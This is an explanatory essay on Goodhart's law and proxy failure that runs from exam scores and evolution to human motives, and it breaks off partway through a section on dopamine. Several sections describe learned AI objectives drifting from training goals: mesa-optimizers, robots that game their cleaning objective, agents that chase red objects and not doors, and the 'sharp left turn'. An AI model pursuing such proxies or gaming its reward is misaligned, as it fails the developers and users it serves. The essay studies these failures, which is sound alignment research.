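# Goodhart's law in human motivation: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures, and what they imply for aligning AI to human preferences

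## The four variants of Goodhart's law and how they apply to motivation

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when policymakers use it for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording in 1996 and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it in 1997.

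School exams are the usual everyday example. When little depends on the results, pupils who know more tend to score higher, so a high score is decent evidence of learning. Suppose an education ministry then ties school funding to scores. Teachers drill past papers and stop teaching whatever the exam doesn't cover. Scores rise, and a high score becomes weaker evidence of learning.

In this example, learning is the target, meaning what a process or agent should achieve. The score is the proxy, a signal people pursue in place of the target because the two have tended to go together. The ministry and the teachers who respond to it are the optimizer, meaning whatever pushes the proxy up. A Goodhart effect occurs when that push weakens or breaks the link between proxy and target.

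Human motives look much like proxies. Hunger, sexual desire, curiosity and the wish for approval draw people towards things that, for most of human history, tended to go along with staying alive and raising children. People can now satisfy several of these motives while getting little of what used to come with them. It is disputed whether this makes the motives failed measures, and what they would be measures of. The answer affects the choice of an alignment target, meaning what an AI system's builders make it promote or respect, because the obvious candidate is whatever people want.

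### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave a simple model of each. In this section, G is the target (the goal) and M is the proxy (the metric).

In regressional Goodhart the proxy equals the target plus noise:

M = G + error

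The error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Picking the option with the highest M selects for both a high G and a high error. Suppose knowledge and luck are independent, normally distributed, and contribute equally to the spread of exam scores. If a pupil scores 20 points above average, the best estimate is that 10 of those points come from knowledge and 10 from luck. In general, the share due to G is the variance of G divided by the variance of M. This happens with every inexact measure. Garrabrant still calls it the most benign of the four variants, because the option with the highest proxy value remains the best bet, even though the chooser gets less than the proxy suggested.

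That comfort depends on how the error is distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes mathematical work on heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. As long as the target has the heavier tail, choosing options with higher proxy values keeps improving the target. As the error's tail grows heavier than the target's, the correlation between proxy and target among the top-scoring options first falls towards zero, and further optimization achieves nothing. The correlation can then turn negative, so that optimizing harder lowers the target's expected value. Intuitively, if a few options have enormous errors, those options fill the top of the ranking.

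Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches conditions in which the old link no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two routes. One is an oversimplified model. Someone learns how G behaves around a familiar state and extends the trend in a straight line, ignoring any curve. A person in a cold room who finds that each step towards the fire feels better has learned such a trend, and it is a poor guide to the last half-metre. The other route is a change of regime:

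G = M + x, as long as M stays at or below a threshold a
G = M + y, once M passes a

If y is far below x, an optimizer that pushes M just past a can lose more in that one step than it gained by raising M to a. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record. Height helps in basketball, but Wadlow reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Garrabrant also classifies the human taste for sugar as an example of this variant, which is debatable.

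An extremal failure can occur without any change in the correlation between M and G. Suppose M and G rise together across a cloud of points, and we remove every point outside a large circle around the average. Among a few dozen of the remaining points, the one with the highest M will usually have a good G. Among billions, the one with the highest M lies at the very edge of the circle, where M is at its maximum and G is only average. This happens because the limits of what is possible, rather than the correlation, now determine which point is selected.

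Causal Goodhart arises when the optimizer raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the target. Garrabrant's illustration is someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball in order to grow. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places at which to intervene, and the school exam has room for all of them:

- The optimizer can act on a shared cause of proxy and target. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests whose scores go together partly because some pupils are good at tests in general. A teacher who trains that general skill lifts both scores, but what remains of the link between them then depends on other things, and it is likely to be looser. The pupils may well be better off. The trouble is that more of the same training buys less and less.
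- The optimizer can act on an intermediary, a step on the path from target to proxy. Knowledge produces correct answers and correct answers produce the score, so a pupil who gets hold of the answer sheet scores well and knows no more than before.
- The optimizer can set the proxy directly, as a teacher does who alters the grades.

People can do all of this knowingly. A teacher who alters grades understands how grades relate to learning. But Garrabrant tentatively offers a case where a person might fool himself by avoiding doctors, because hearing no bad news usually goes with being healthy.

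Adversarial Goodhart brings in a second agent with its own goal, who exploits the fact that someone is pursuing the proxy. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, open with a well-documented instance. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for every dead rat, and later one cent for every rat tail. Residents delivered tails by the thousand. Rats without tails began to turn up around the city, and some enterprising people bred rats for the bounty. When the programme ended the breeders let their stock go, and Hanoi had more rats than ever. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model the bounty adds the regulator's metric to whatever the agent already wanted:

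agent's new goal = agent's old goal + M

The agent then looks for a cause of M that the regulator overlooked, which in Hanoi was breeding.

An adversary can also get what it wants without any bounty. In a second model, the regulator's proxy is M = G + X, where X is an irrelevant feature that averages zero. The agent moves first and keeps only options for which X multiplied by the agent's own goal is large. These are options in which both factors are high or both are strongly negative. The regulator then picks options with high M, which favours high X and so discards most of the second kind, leaving mostly options that score high on the agent's goal.

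### Selecting and intervening

Regressional and extremal failures require only selection, in which the optimizer picks an existing option, or a possible state of the world, with a high proxy value. In the causal variant, the optimizer changes something to raise the proxy. Garrabrant uses this difference as a test, since causal failures disappear if one merely samples a world in which the proxy happens to be high. A coach who recruits tall strangers may be disappointed by their play, but recruiting them doesn't change the relation between height and skill. Someone who puts lifts in his shoes raises his measured height without gaining any of the traits that usually come with being tall.

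Mistakes about causes can also do harm when an optimizer only selects. Manheim and Garrabrant note that overlooking another cause of the proxy then makes a regressional or extremal failure worse, but never produces a causal one.

The distinction between selecting and intervening matters a lot for motivation. A forager who takes the sweetest fruit on the bush selects, and the worst likely result is a fruit that tastes better than it nourishes. A cook who adds a sweetener intervenes. Most people who happen to feel well probably are well, but a painkiller makes someone with a broken ankle feel better without healing the bone. An animal with few tools mostly has to select, while people have long been able to intervene on the stimuli that please them and can now do so with great precision.

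John and colleagues divide the variants in nearly the same way. They treat the regressional and extremal variants as problems of inference, in which the optimizer reaches a region where its estimate is poor, and the causal and adversarial variants as problems of control, in which someone's action changes the world. They add that the distinction blurs as soon as anyone acts on a faulty inference. That is fair, and it applies to nearly every case of motivation, since people act on what attracts them. But we can still ask the question behind Garrabrant's test, which is whether the same reward would have been a good sign if the person had simply come across it.

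### Whose target, and which proxy

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect in terms of a goal "which the optimizer intends", so anyone who calls a motive a failed proxy has to name the optimizer and the goal. For human motives, there are three common choices of optimizer and goal.

| Optimizer | Target | Proxy | What a Goodhart effect would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genetic fitness | Drives and pleasures | People satisfy the drives and leave fewer descendants |
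| A person | That person's own good | Felt reward | The person gets the reward and lives worse for it |
| An AI system or a firm | The user's good | The user's choices | The user chooses the product more often and gains less, or loses, by it |

Genetic fitness means success in passing on copies of one's genes, including through relatives. The term "a person's own good" is deliberately vague because philosophers disagree about whether that good consists in health, happiness, the satisfaction of desires or something else. Felt reward covers both wanting, the pull towards a reward, and liking, the pleasure taken in it, and a person can have one without the other. Revealed preferences are those that economists infer from people's choices. Considered preferences are what a person would want after calm, informed reflection. If revealed and considered preferences never differed, an AI system could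 safely take the user's choices as its guide.

Whether a drive has failed depends on the standard used to judge it, as contraception shows. Sexual desire once led fairly reliably to children, but a couple who use contraception keep the pleasure and prevent the children. Judged by genetic fitness, the drive has failed almost completely. Judged by the couple's own good, it may have succeeded, since they wanted each other and did not want a baby. George Ainslie points out in a commentary published with the article by John and colleagues that birth control raises welfare and lowers the number of offspring. An AI system that helps the couple find a clinic has served them well if their request reflects what is good for them.

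Natural selection fits the scheme awkwardly because it has no intentions. John and colleagues address this with teleonomy, biologists' practice of describing a system as if it had goals because the description explains its features economically. In another commentary, Jonathan Bartlett objects that, without rules for identifying such goals, investigators can assign whatever purpose suits them. John and colleagues reply that there is no correct goal. They concede that one can always find some goal by which a system has not failed, and that a claim of failure holds only relative to the goal its author has chosen. The claim that human desire is "misaligned" with evolution is therefore weaker than it sounds.

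The other difficulty is that the optimizer's role is split between evolution and the person. Manheim and Garrabrant count evolution as a form of selection pressure, but that pressure acts on how many descendants organisms leave and affects drives only through their effect on that number. Evolution therefore supplies the target and the person pursues the proxy, such as the sweet taste or the orgasm, whereas a ministry that sets exams to improve learning does both.

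The entry for firms also needs a caveat, because a firm that aims at profit and earns it by selling people harmful things has succeeded by its own standard. It belongs in the bottom row only if its job is to serve the user. Otherwise it is the second agent in an adversarial failure, and the person in the row above is the victim.

### Evolutionary mismatch

Biologists say a trait shows evolutionary mismatch if it served fitness in past environments and serves it worse in the present one. *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch* (Griffiths and Bourrat, 2023) gives a more general definition, in which a trait is mismatched if it does worse on some measure, or "currency", in the organism's present environment than it would in a reference environment. The currency is usually fitness. Earlier biologists called this adaptive lag, because the environment changes faster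 than natural selection can follow. The word "mismatch" came into use for it in 1988.

Definitions of evolutionary mismatch differ. Manus (2018), in *Evolutionary mismatch*, defines it by genes, as a case where variants that used to be adaptive are no longer favoured in a new environment. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* defines it by function, as a change in the environment that makes it harder or impossible for a trait to produce the effects for which it was selected. A case can fit the first definition but not the second, because a trait may still produce those effects when they no longer lead to more descendants.

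The reference environment is the weak part of a mismatch explanation. Critics have objected that a species lives in many environments while a trait evolves, and that organisms change their surroundings. Griffiths and Bourrat answer that the ancestral environment is a set of values in a model of natural selection, an average of past conditions weighted by how much they mattered for the trait, rather than a particular place or period. They concede that a mismatch explanation is only as rigorous as the evidence for those values, and that it is safest where something that stayed nearly constant through human evolution has changed within recorded history. Their example is the virtual disappearance of gut worms from rich countries, and few claims about ancestral social life have comparable support.

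Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, describe three forms of mismatch. In the first, a cue is weaker or stronger than its ancestral version. Frogs in urban wetlands, for example, hear thinner mating choruses, while an exaggerated cue can become a supernormal stimulus, which draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved. In the second, a new cue replaces the ancestral one, as when moths steer by street lamps instead of the moon. In the third, the response works normally but leads to harm, as when migrating thrushes fly along their usual course into a glass wall. Yong and colleagues also warn against treating every misery as a mismatch. Anxiety in the face of a threat and pain after a loss are normal responses from systems that evolved to produce them.

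Mismatch and Goodhart's law overlap, but each can occur without the other. A moth drawn to a street lamp is mismatched, but no one put up the lamp to satisfy moths, and no optimizer drove the cue away from what it used to indicate. In their reply to commentators, John and colleagues distinguish open proxy failure, in which the proxy is poor for reasons outside the optimization, from closed proxy failure, in which the optimization makes the proxy worse. Relying more heavily on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse. A changed environment is therefore not enough to establish a Goodhart effect in human motives; someone, whether the person or a supplier, has to be optimizing for the signal.

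Proxies can also fail even when an organism's genes suit its environment. Griffiths and Bourrat describe a water flea that grows armour when it detects chemical traces of predators, then ends up in a pool without predators. The flea followed a good rule in the kind of environment the rule evolved for, but was unlucky. Cues were noisy in ancestral environments too, so motives have been subject to some regressional error since they first evolved.

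### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post written in reply to Garrabrant, argues that the regressional variant is not Goodhart's law at all. If taller players are better on average all the way up the scale, then height is as good a guide among the very tall as among everyone else, and the coach's use of it doesn't make it less accurate. The post would keep the name for failures that go beyond this irreducible error. The objection seems right, or nearly so, when the noise is well-behaved, but it has less force when the error is heavy-tailed, because harder selection then weakens the link between the measure and the goal.

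The post criticizes the adversarial category as too broad, and Manheim largely agreed. He replied on the same page that the 2018 paper had itself called this variant less clear than the others, and that every failure involving several agents is fundamentally one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. The other labels describe how the link between proxy and target broke, while "adversarial" describes who broke it. A snack engineered to be sweeter than any fruit could therefore be both an extremal and an adversarial failure, and Manheim and Garrabrant say themselves that the forms often occur together. The post observes that because the categories are framed in such different terms, nobody can show that they exclude one another or cover every case. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* likewise credits the taxonomy with separating cases but not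 with fully formalizing them.

John and colleagues go further and propose a single mechanism, proxy failure, for everything from exam results to peacock tails and addiction in the brain. A regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. The agents may be passive things, such as habits or plumage patterns. Pressure on the proxy to diverge from the goal builds up if what happens to the agents depends on the proxy and the system is complex enough to contain ways of producing the proxy that do not serve the goal. These ways often take less effort or fewer resources, so agents drift towards them, either deliberately or by blind trial and error. This pressure does not guarantee failure. If the regulator itself faces selection, as a company does when it can go bankrupt, that selection limits how far the proxy can diverge from the goal.

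The proposal explains why so many fields have discovered the same pattern independently. John and colleagues acknowledge that it is still a sketch. The link between complexity and failure needs rigorous testing, and they do not know what a formal model of the unified mechanism would look like. The proposal also merges cases that call for different remedies. For regressional error, Garrabrant recommends still choosing the highest proxy value but expecting less from it. For extremal error, he recommends choosing a high value within the familiar range, and for causal error, checking that the proxy causes the target before intervening on it. For adversarial error, he suggests little beyond keeping the proxy secret, which is hard when the proxy is a taste for sugar, since every food company already knows about it.

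## Whether human motives are failed proxies for genetic fitness

People inherit their motives from ancestors who reproduced, though almost none of those ancestors knew about genes. They ate because food tasted good and looked after their children because they loved them. On one view, these motives are failed proxies for genetic fitness, because people still want the same things when getting them produces no descendants.

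This view interests AI safety researchers because it looks like a precedent for AI training. Developers adjust an AI system until it scores well on some measure, and they hope the system will pursue whatever the measure stands for. Natural selection shaped animals in a similar way for hundreds of millions of years and produced a species that cares about things other than genetic fitness. Some critics say this account misdescribes selection or exaggerates how far human motives have strayed from fitness. Others say evolution is the wrong process to compare with AI training.

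### Organisms as executors of adaptations

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers to reproduce. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their explanation that natural selection cannot "see" one organism in one situation and tailor its behaviour to fit. Selection can only spread responses that helped reproduction on average across very many lives, and an organism then responds in those ways whether or not they help in its own case.

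Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, took up the phrase in his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. His main example is the taste bud, a molecular sensor wired to make people want more food like the food they just ate. Fifty thousand years ago this led people to sugar and fat, which were scarce and vital. The sensor doesn't register whether calories are scarce, so it has the same effect in a country full of cheap chocolate. Yudkowsky argues that eating the chocolate now leads to weight gain, then to fewer dates and fewer children. He gives no data for the last steps, but the argument doesn't depend on them, because taste buds would respond the same way whatever the effect on reproduction. The wiki adds a test. If taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers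 disgusting.

Calling a dieter's craving for sugar a malfunction assumes that the taste for sugar has a purpose, which is to get calories. Yudkowsky compares looking for that purpose in the taste itself to looking for a screwdriver's purpose inside the screwdriver. The designer had a purpose in mind, but a murderer can use the tool as a weapon and a child can use it as a chisel. Yudkowsky separates a trait's cause, shape, consequences and meaning. The cause of the taste bud is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar and had children. Its shape is the sensor and its wiring. Its consequences now include obesity, and what chocolate means is up to the person eating it. Only the shape is inside the person, and it contains no instruction to reproduce.

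Defenders of the evolutionary precedent test whether people want fitness itself by imagining offers that a real fitness maximizer would accept. Suppose a surgeon could replace your enjoyment of scenery and paintings with machinery that did the same job better, such as steering you towards safe places with plenty of food. If losing that enjoyment might put off potential partners, the surgeon would make you more attractive to compensate. Most people would still refuse, for reasons unrelated to how many descendants they would have. Parents would also go on loving a child whose genome had been replaced. These cases are persuasive evidence of what people value, but weaker evidence of how much fitness they are losing, since selection has had a long time to find small changes of mind that would have produced more descendants.

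Fitness itself is missing from the list of human motives because a mutation can make a familiar signal more attractive but can't create a desire for a concept that no brain can yet grasp. Animals had been seeking food, warmth and mates for hundreds of millions of years before Gregor Mendel worked out the rules of inheritance in the 1860s. Biologists defined inclusive fitness, the version that counts relatives, only in the 1960s.

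### Learned objectives that differ from the training objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument a technical form. It defines "optimizer" narrowly, as a system that searches through possible options for those that score high on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching, so the cap is not an optimizer. Most organisms, including plants, don't search either. They follow rules that selection has already picked out. People count as optimizers because they make plans and compare them.

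When a search for good systems turns up a system that also searches, there are two objectives to keep track of. Hubinger and colleagues call the outer process the base optimizer and the system it finds a mesa-optimizer. In the evolutionary case, the base objective is roughly genetic fitness and the mesa-objective is whatever the brain pursues. The two are related as follows:

chosen θ = the θ whose behaviour has the highest average O_base
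behaviour of θ = the behaviour with the highest average O_mesa, given θ

Here θ is the inner system's settings, such as the connection strengths in an artificial neural network. O_base is the outer search's objective, and O_mesa is the inner system's. The outer search scores only behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between inner objectives that produce the same behaviour during training.

Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and training rewards light. A system whose goal is light and a system whose goal is to press the button will both press it as often as they can. In another of the paper's examples, every door in a set of training mazes is red. An agent that has learned to reach red things passes every test. In a maze with blue doors, it may ignore them and head for some red object that isn't a door.

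The paper describes two basic ways in which an inner objective can temporarily align with the base objective. In the first, pursuing the inner objective brings about the base objective. A cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors leaves them clean, until it learns that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. In the second, achieving the base objective serves the inner one. A robot whose objective is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner cleans the floor because the dust is there, until it learns that it can vacuum soil from a potted plant instead. Sexual desire fits the first pattern, since satisfying it used to cause pregnancies. A wish for status in a community that honours large families fits the second. Both robots are examples of causal Goodhart.

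Hubinger and colleagues also explain why an outer search would tend to settle on proxies. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain simply tries not to stub it. Selection has in effect built the link between injury and reproduction into the dislike of pain, so the child can spend its mental effort on better plans. DNA also has to encode the brain's design, which favours short descriptions. Early humans couldn't have learned from their senses that DNA existed, so a desire aimed at fitness would have needed an inborn model of genetics. Food and pain are much easier to specify because an animal can sense them directly.

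The paper does not rely heavily on the comparison with evolution. A footnote describes it as an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof", but says it is unlikely to stand up to intense scrutiny. Even a loose analogy can supply an existence proof, because if the description is right, selection for one thing has at least once produced minds that pursue others.

### Whether fitness is what selection selects for

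Critics dispute that description. Suppose someone breeds peppered moths and likes them pale, and that colour depends mostly on one gene with a pale and a dark variant. Of 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder judges by eye, and keeps all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. Each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene. The pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark variant goes from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5.

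The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the two fitness figures measure how strongly she favoured it. Moths with any trait she favoured would have had the higher figure, so it would be odd to say that she was selecting for fitness and that paleness happened to help. Critics of the evolutionary precedent make the same argument about nature, where birds do the selecting by eating the moths they can see.

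On this account, natural selection has favoured many traits, some of them opposites. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths became common, and when the air cleared, the pale ones returned. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their competitors and an antidote that protects them. Once every surviving neighbour has the antidote, the toxin wastes energy and selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, which makes the toxin advantageous again. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, but once every bush has become a tree, they all shade one another and each has less energy left for fruit.

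If selection has no fixed target, "selected for fitness" is shorthand for a long and changing list of traits. Humans still have most of the motives on that list, such as caring about their children.

Defenders reply that a constant rule lies behind the changing traits. A species may grow long fur in cold places and short fur in warm ones, and selection can favour that conditional rule throughout. With enough such clauses, one could write out fitness as a single enormous strategy. Defenders also say that the objection proves too much, because it would apply equally to neural networks. Up close, training a network is only a series of small adjustments, each of which reduces the error on the current batch of examples, yet we still say that the developers trained it to recognize pictures. The critics answer that the correct label for a picture of a cat stays the same throughout training, while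 selection favours toxin-making bacteria at some times and disfavours them at others. A closer parallel would be a program that is rewarded for winning at Go until it wins consistently, and is then rewarded for losing.

The trait-by-trait description also has a weakness. If every trait that spread through selection counts as one that selection favoured, the description can't turn out to be wrong, and it predicts very little. Biologists can use the concept of fitness to predict, for example, that animals will help close relatives more readily than distant ones, which nobody would guess from a list of traits that spread in the past. That is a good reason to keep the concept, but it doesn't make fitness a goal. Any verdict of proxy failure requires someone to choose the goal, and here biologists and writers on AI chose it.

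### How far people have strayed

Even if genetic fitness is the target, human motives may not have missed it by much. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, a forum post on AI safety, argues that the cautionary tale about sex without children is incomplete, because most people want children as well as sex. Some go through IVF to have a baby, though it is expensive and unpleasant and involves none of the pleasure of sex. Sexual desire alone could never have been enough, because infants need years of care and die if nobody wants to provide it. Selection therefore also had to favour parental love, a motive that is aimed almost directly at the target.

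A commenter on the same post replies that a man can father hundreds of children through sperm donation for little more than the cost of travel. Most men have one or two at most, so the commenter estimates that nearly all of them pass up a fitness gain of more than 10,000 per cent. By comparison, the ability to digest milk in adulthood, one of the strongest known cases of recent selection in humans, carried an advantage of about 5 per cent. A man who really wanted fitness would live frugally and spend his income on surrogate mothers.

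The percentage holds for only one man at a time. If every man went to the clinic, there would be far too few recipients, and the average man would gain nothing. The example is still strong evidence about motives, since almost nobody takes up even the opportunities that exist. Critics respond that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment, so no taste for using them could have evolved. Defenders agree and say that this is their point. Both sides accept the same facts, but critics describe them as old motives in a new setting, while defenders describe them as a failure to pursue the target.

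Another defence of human motives is that they have served genetic fitness well overall. There are more than eight billion people, in large part because of the human brain. By this argument, pursuits that produce no children have a negligible effect compared with that growth. On this view, people who fear a similar gap between an AI's goals and human preferences should ask how much good the system does on balance, since no design will be perfect.

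Defenders of the precedent answer that people have so far had few options they strongly prefer that also destroy their fitness, but they expect future technology to supply more. If people could copy their minds into computers, for instance, many might do so and leave their genes behind. The critics say that this replaces the argument from history with a forecast, which seems fair. But the population figures are weaker evidence than the critics suggest. Selection depends on how well genes spread relative to others in the same population, and a species can multiply even while many of its members ignore chances to outbreed their neighbours.

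People disagree partly about how large a change the human precedent should lead us to expect. Nearly everyone accepts a weak version, in which drives stay the same while their consequences change by some unknown amount. In a strong version, which some writers call the "sharp left turn", an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new fields but its good behaviour does not. Critics find nothing like this in human history. A tribal warrior might despise office life, but he would understand a modern athlete's wish to win, and he would probably cheer if he heard that people had wiped out a deadly disease.

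Defenders draw the opposite lesson from smallpox. The drives to breathe and blink each lead to almost only one behaviour, while curiosity and the fear of death largely leave people to work out how to satisfy them. The same drives that once led people to try unfamiliar plants later led their descendants to make vaccines and eradicate the disease. A mind can therefore begin to behave in drastically new ways without acquiring a new motive. People approve of what curiosity and compassion have led to because those drives are their own, but they could not count on approving of what an AI's drives led to.

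### Why a good designer might not reward fitness

So far both sides have treated the gap between motives and fitness as a defect and argued about its size. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) treats the matter as a design problem. The problem is to choose what an animal should enjoy so that it has as many descendants as possible, given that it must learn most of its behaviour during its own life.

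Their tool is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to act so as to collect more of them. A reward function is the rule that assigns the numbers. Fitness is a separate score for the agent's whole life, and the agent need not know it. For a given kind of agent, let R be the set of reward functions it could have. Then

best reward function = the r in R with the highest average F(h)

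where h is the agent's life history when it learns from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The average runs over all the environments into which the agent might be born.

One of the rules in R uses fitness itself as the reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment of the same idea, that the best rule in R can by definition never do worse than this one. The experiments test whether some other rule does better, and by how much.

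In their first experiment of 2009, Singh and colleagues put an agent on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gains one point of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry. Eating removes hunger for one step, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but it removes thirst, which then has a 10 per cent chance of returning at each later step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many produced more fitness than the best function that rewarded fitness alone, and all of those penalized thirst. The best function gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. With that function, the agent gets an immediate signal that drinking has improved its position, whereas an agent rewarded only for food has to learn the value of water from the meals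 that follow.

Fitness was very sensitive to the size of the penalty. It peaked when the difference between the two rewards was 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value beat the fitness-based rule. Some rules rewarded relief from thirst so heavily that the agent was seldom thirsty and seldom ate. Relief from thirst was a useful proxy for meals, but these rules produced a small Goodhart effect by rewarding it too much.

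The second experiment has two boxes that can contain food. The agent must open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escapes. An open box then takes ten steps on average to close again. In one version, agents live for 20,000 steps and no food appears during the first half. The best of 54,000 reward functions reduced the penalty for hunger from −0.05 to −0.01 whenever one of the boxes was half open, so the agent spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes. When food arrived, it already knew where the boxes were and what to do with them, and ran back and forth between the two. Agents with fitness-based rewards still had to learn that opening boxes led to food. They mostly settled beside one box and waited for it to close.

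At step 9,000, the agent was spending its time on an activity that had never raised its fitness, but this was not a design fault. Human curiosity and play may be similar. Children explore soon after birth, long before they could have learned that exploring leads to food, and hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat.

The advantage of the indirect reward comes from the agent's limitations. With unlimited time, the learning method in these experiments would find the best behaviour for whatever rewards it received, but the agent's lifetime is finite. Sorg, Singh and Lewis state more generally in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that the designer of a limited agent can gain by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. Fitness would also be a poor learning signal for real animals because evidence of it arrives late and is mixed with luck, and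 because rivals could learn to fake whatever cues an animal used to estimate it.

The argument does not show that human motives are the best available. Singh and colleagues tested each of thousands of rules on a toy problem, and natural selection does not search that way. More importantly, a reward function is best only for a particular range of environments. If the food disappeared for good, an agent that still gained reward from a half-open box could keep opening boxes for the rest of its life. A gap between motive and fitness is therefore not evidence that the motive was badly designed for the environment where it evolved, but the experiments can't show how well it will work in other environments.

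If limited learners do better with proxies, a love of play or music doesn't show that selection failed, which helps critics of the precedent. But the argument also supports the reasoning of Hubinger and colleagues about the stubbed toe, because it implies that a training process that works well will tend to produce proxies suited to the conditions of training. A developer might then see excellent results until those conditions change.

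### Which process to compare with the training of an AI

Whether selection has a target affects what people conclude about AI. If the target is fitness, human beings were trained for one thing and came to want others. But if selection favoured particular traits, those traits survived an enormous change of circumstances, which suggests that an AI trained to care about people might go on doing so as its abilities grew.

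The agent in the maze with red doors shows how much that conclusion takes for granted. In the critics' terms, an agent that heads for red objects is consistent, because it keeps doing what training reinforced, but its developer wanted it to find doors. The critics' better point is that developers can use the record of what they reinforced to predict what the system will do. How much this helps depends on whether they notice, before the system leaves the training maze, that every door was red.

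The other crux is which process AI training resembles. Evolution and machine learning both keep what scores well, but they differ in ways that seem to favour developers. Evolution can alter a brain only through the genome, while training adjusts a network's connections directly. Developers can reward whatever behaviour they like and hold the standard fixed from the start. A modern AI system can also represent its developers' goal in some form during training, whereas no early human could have represented genetic fitness. But the problem of the button and the lamp remains, because a system that understands what its developers want may still have learned to pursue something that merely coincided with it during training.

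Some critics would use a single human life as the comparison instead of evolution. On their view, the genome builds reward circuits and rules for learning, and a person's values develop from these through childhood experience rather than being stored in the genome. A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* argues that this process fairly reliably produces people who are kind to one another, and that AI researchers should find out how. They would not have to repeat the evolutionary history behind it, just as the Wright brothers learned from birds without re-evolving them.

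Others on the page doubt that the process is good enough to copy. They argue that people are kind mostly to other people, and that a powerful AI might treat humans as most humans treat ants. The idea's defender answers with a rough calculation. Suppose only one person in a thousand is as kind to the weak as we would want an AI to be. Picking out that person takes about as much selection as ten yes-or-no choices (2 to the power of 10 is 1,024), far less than training can apply. By this estimate, ordinary human learning already comes close to what we need.

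The calculation assumes that the person choosing can observe kindness directly. In practice, they must rely on signs of kindness, which are a proxy like any other. Some of the thousand will by luck look kinder than they are, and some will have taken care to look kind. The commenter accepts that kindness may be harder to select for than stand-ins that are easier to observe.

Another difficulty with the comparison to a single life is that it puts the developers in the role of the genome, which has to specify what counts as a reward before any learning begins. If the genome gets this wrong, learning makes matters worse. An early animal whose circuits treated getting closer to a large predator as a reward would have become better at swimming towards predators until one ate it. An immense number of animals with bad reward circuits died over half a billion years. A human child learns from circuits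 that have been through that selection, while an AI system learns from rewards that its developers wrote recently.

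## The view that motives are proxies for a person's own good

On a second reading of the proxy claim, felt reward is a proxy for the person's own good, meaning health, wellbeing or the aims that person holds on reflection. Few people judge their motives by how many descendants they are likely to leave. A man who gambles away his wages, for example, worries about the rent, his marriage and his sleep.

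On this view, a couple who use contraception have suffered no failure, but the gambler has, because the thrill that keeps him at the machine brings nothing else he cares about. Judged by genetic fitness, he would do better than the couple if he had four children and they had none.

Taking a person's own good as the target also removes an awkward feature of the evolutionary reading, in which natural selection supplies the target and the person pursues the proxy. Here the same person does both, but the view requires an account of what that person's good is.

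### Dopamine as the brain's proxy for value

John and colleagues apply their general account of proxy failure to the brain, and believe they are the first to do so. They write that the brain promotes the organism's fitness, utility or wellbeing, and that their account works with any of the three. In their broad outline, the regulator is the organism, which can monitor its own thinking. Their detailed version narrows the regulator to a circuit that links the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help to select actions), the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex, and gives some behaviours priority over others.

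The agents in this scheme are patterns of neural activity that represent plans, habits and foods. They compete in the sense that attention, energy and time given to one leave less for the rest. They have no intentions and can't cheat. The proxy is dopamine, a chemical signal, together with the changes it makes to connections between nerve cells.

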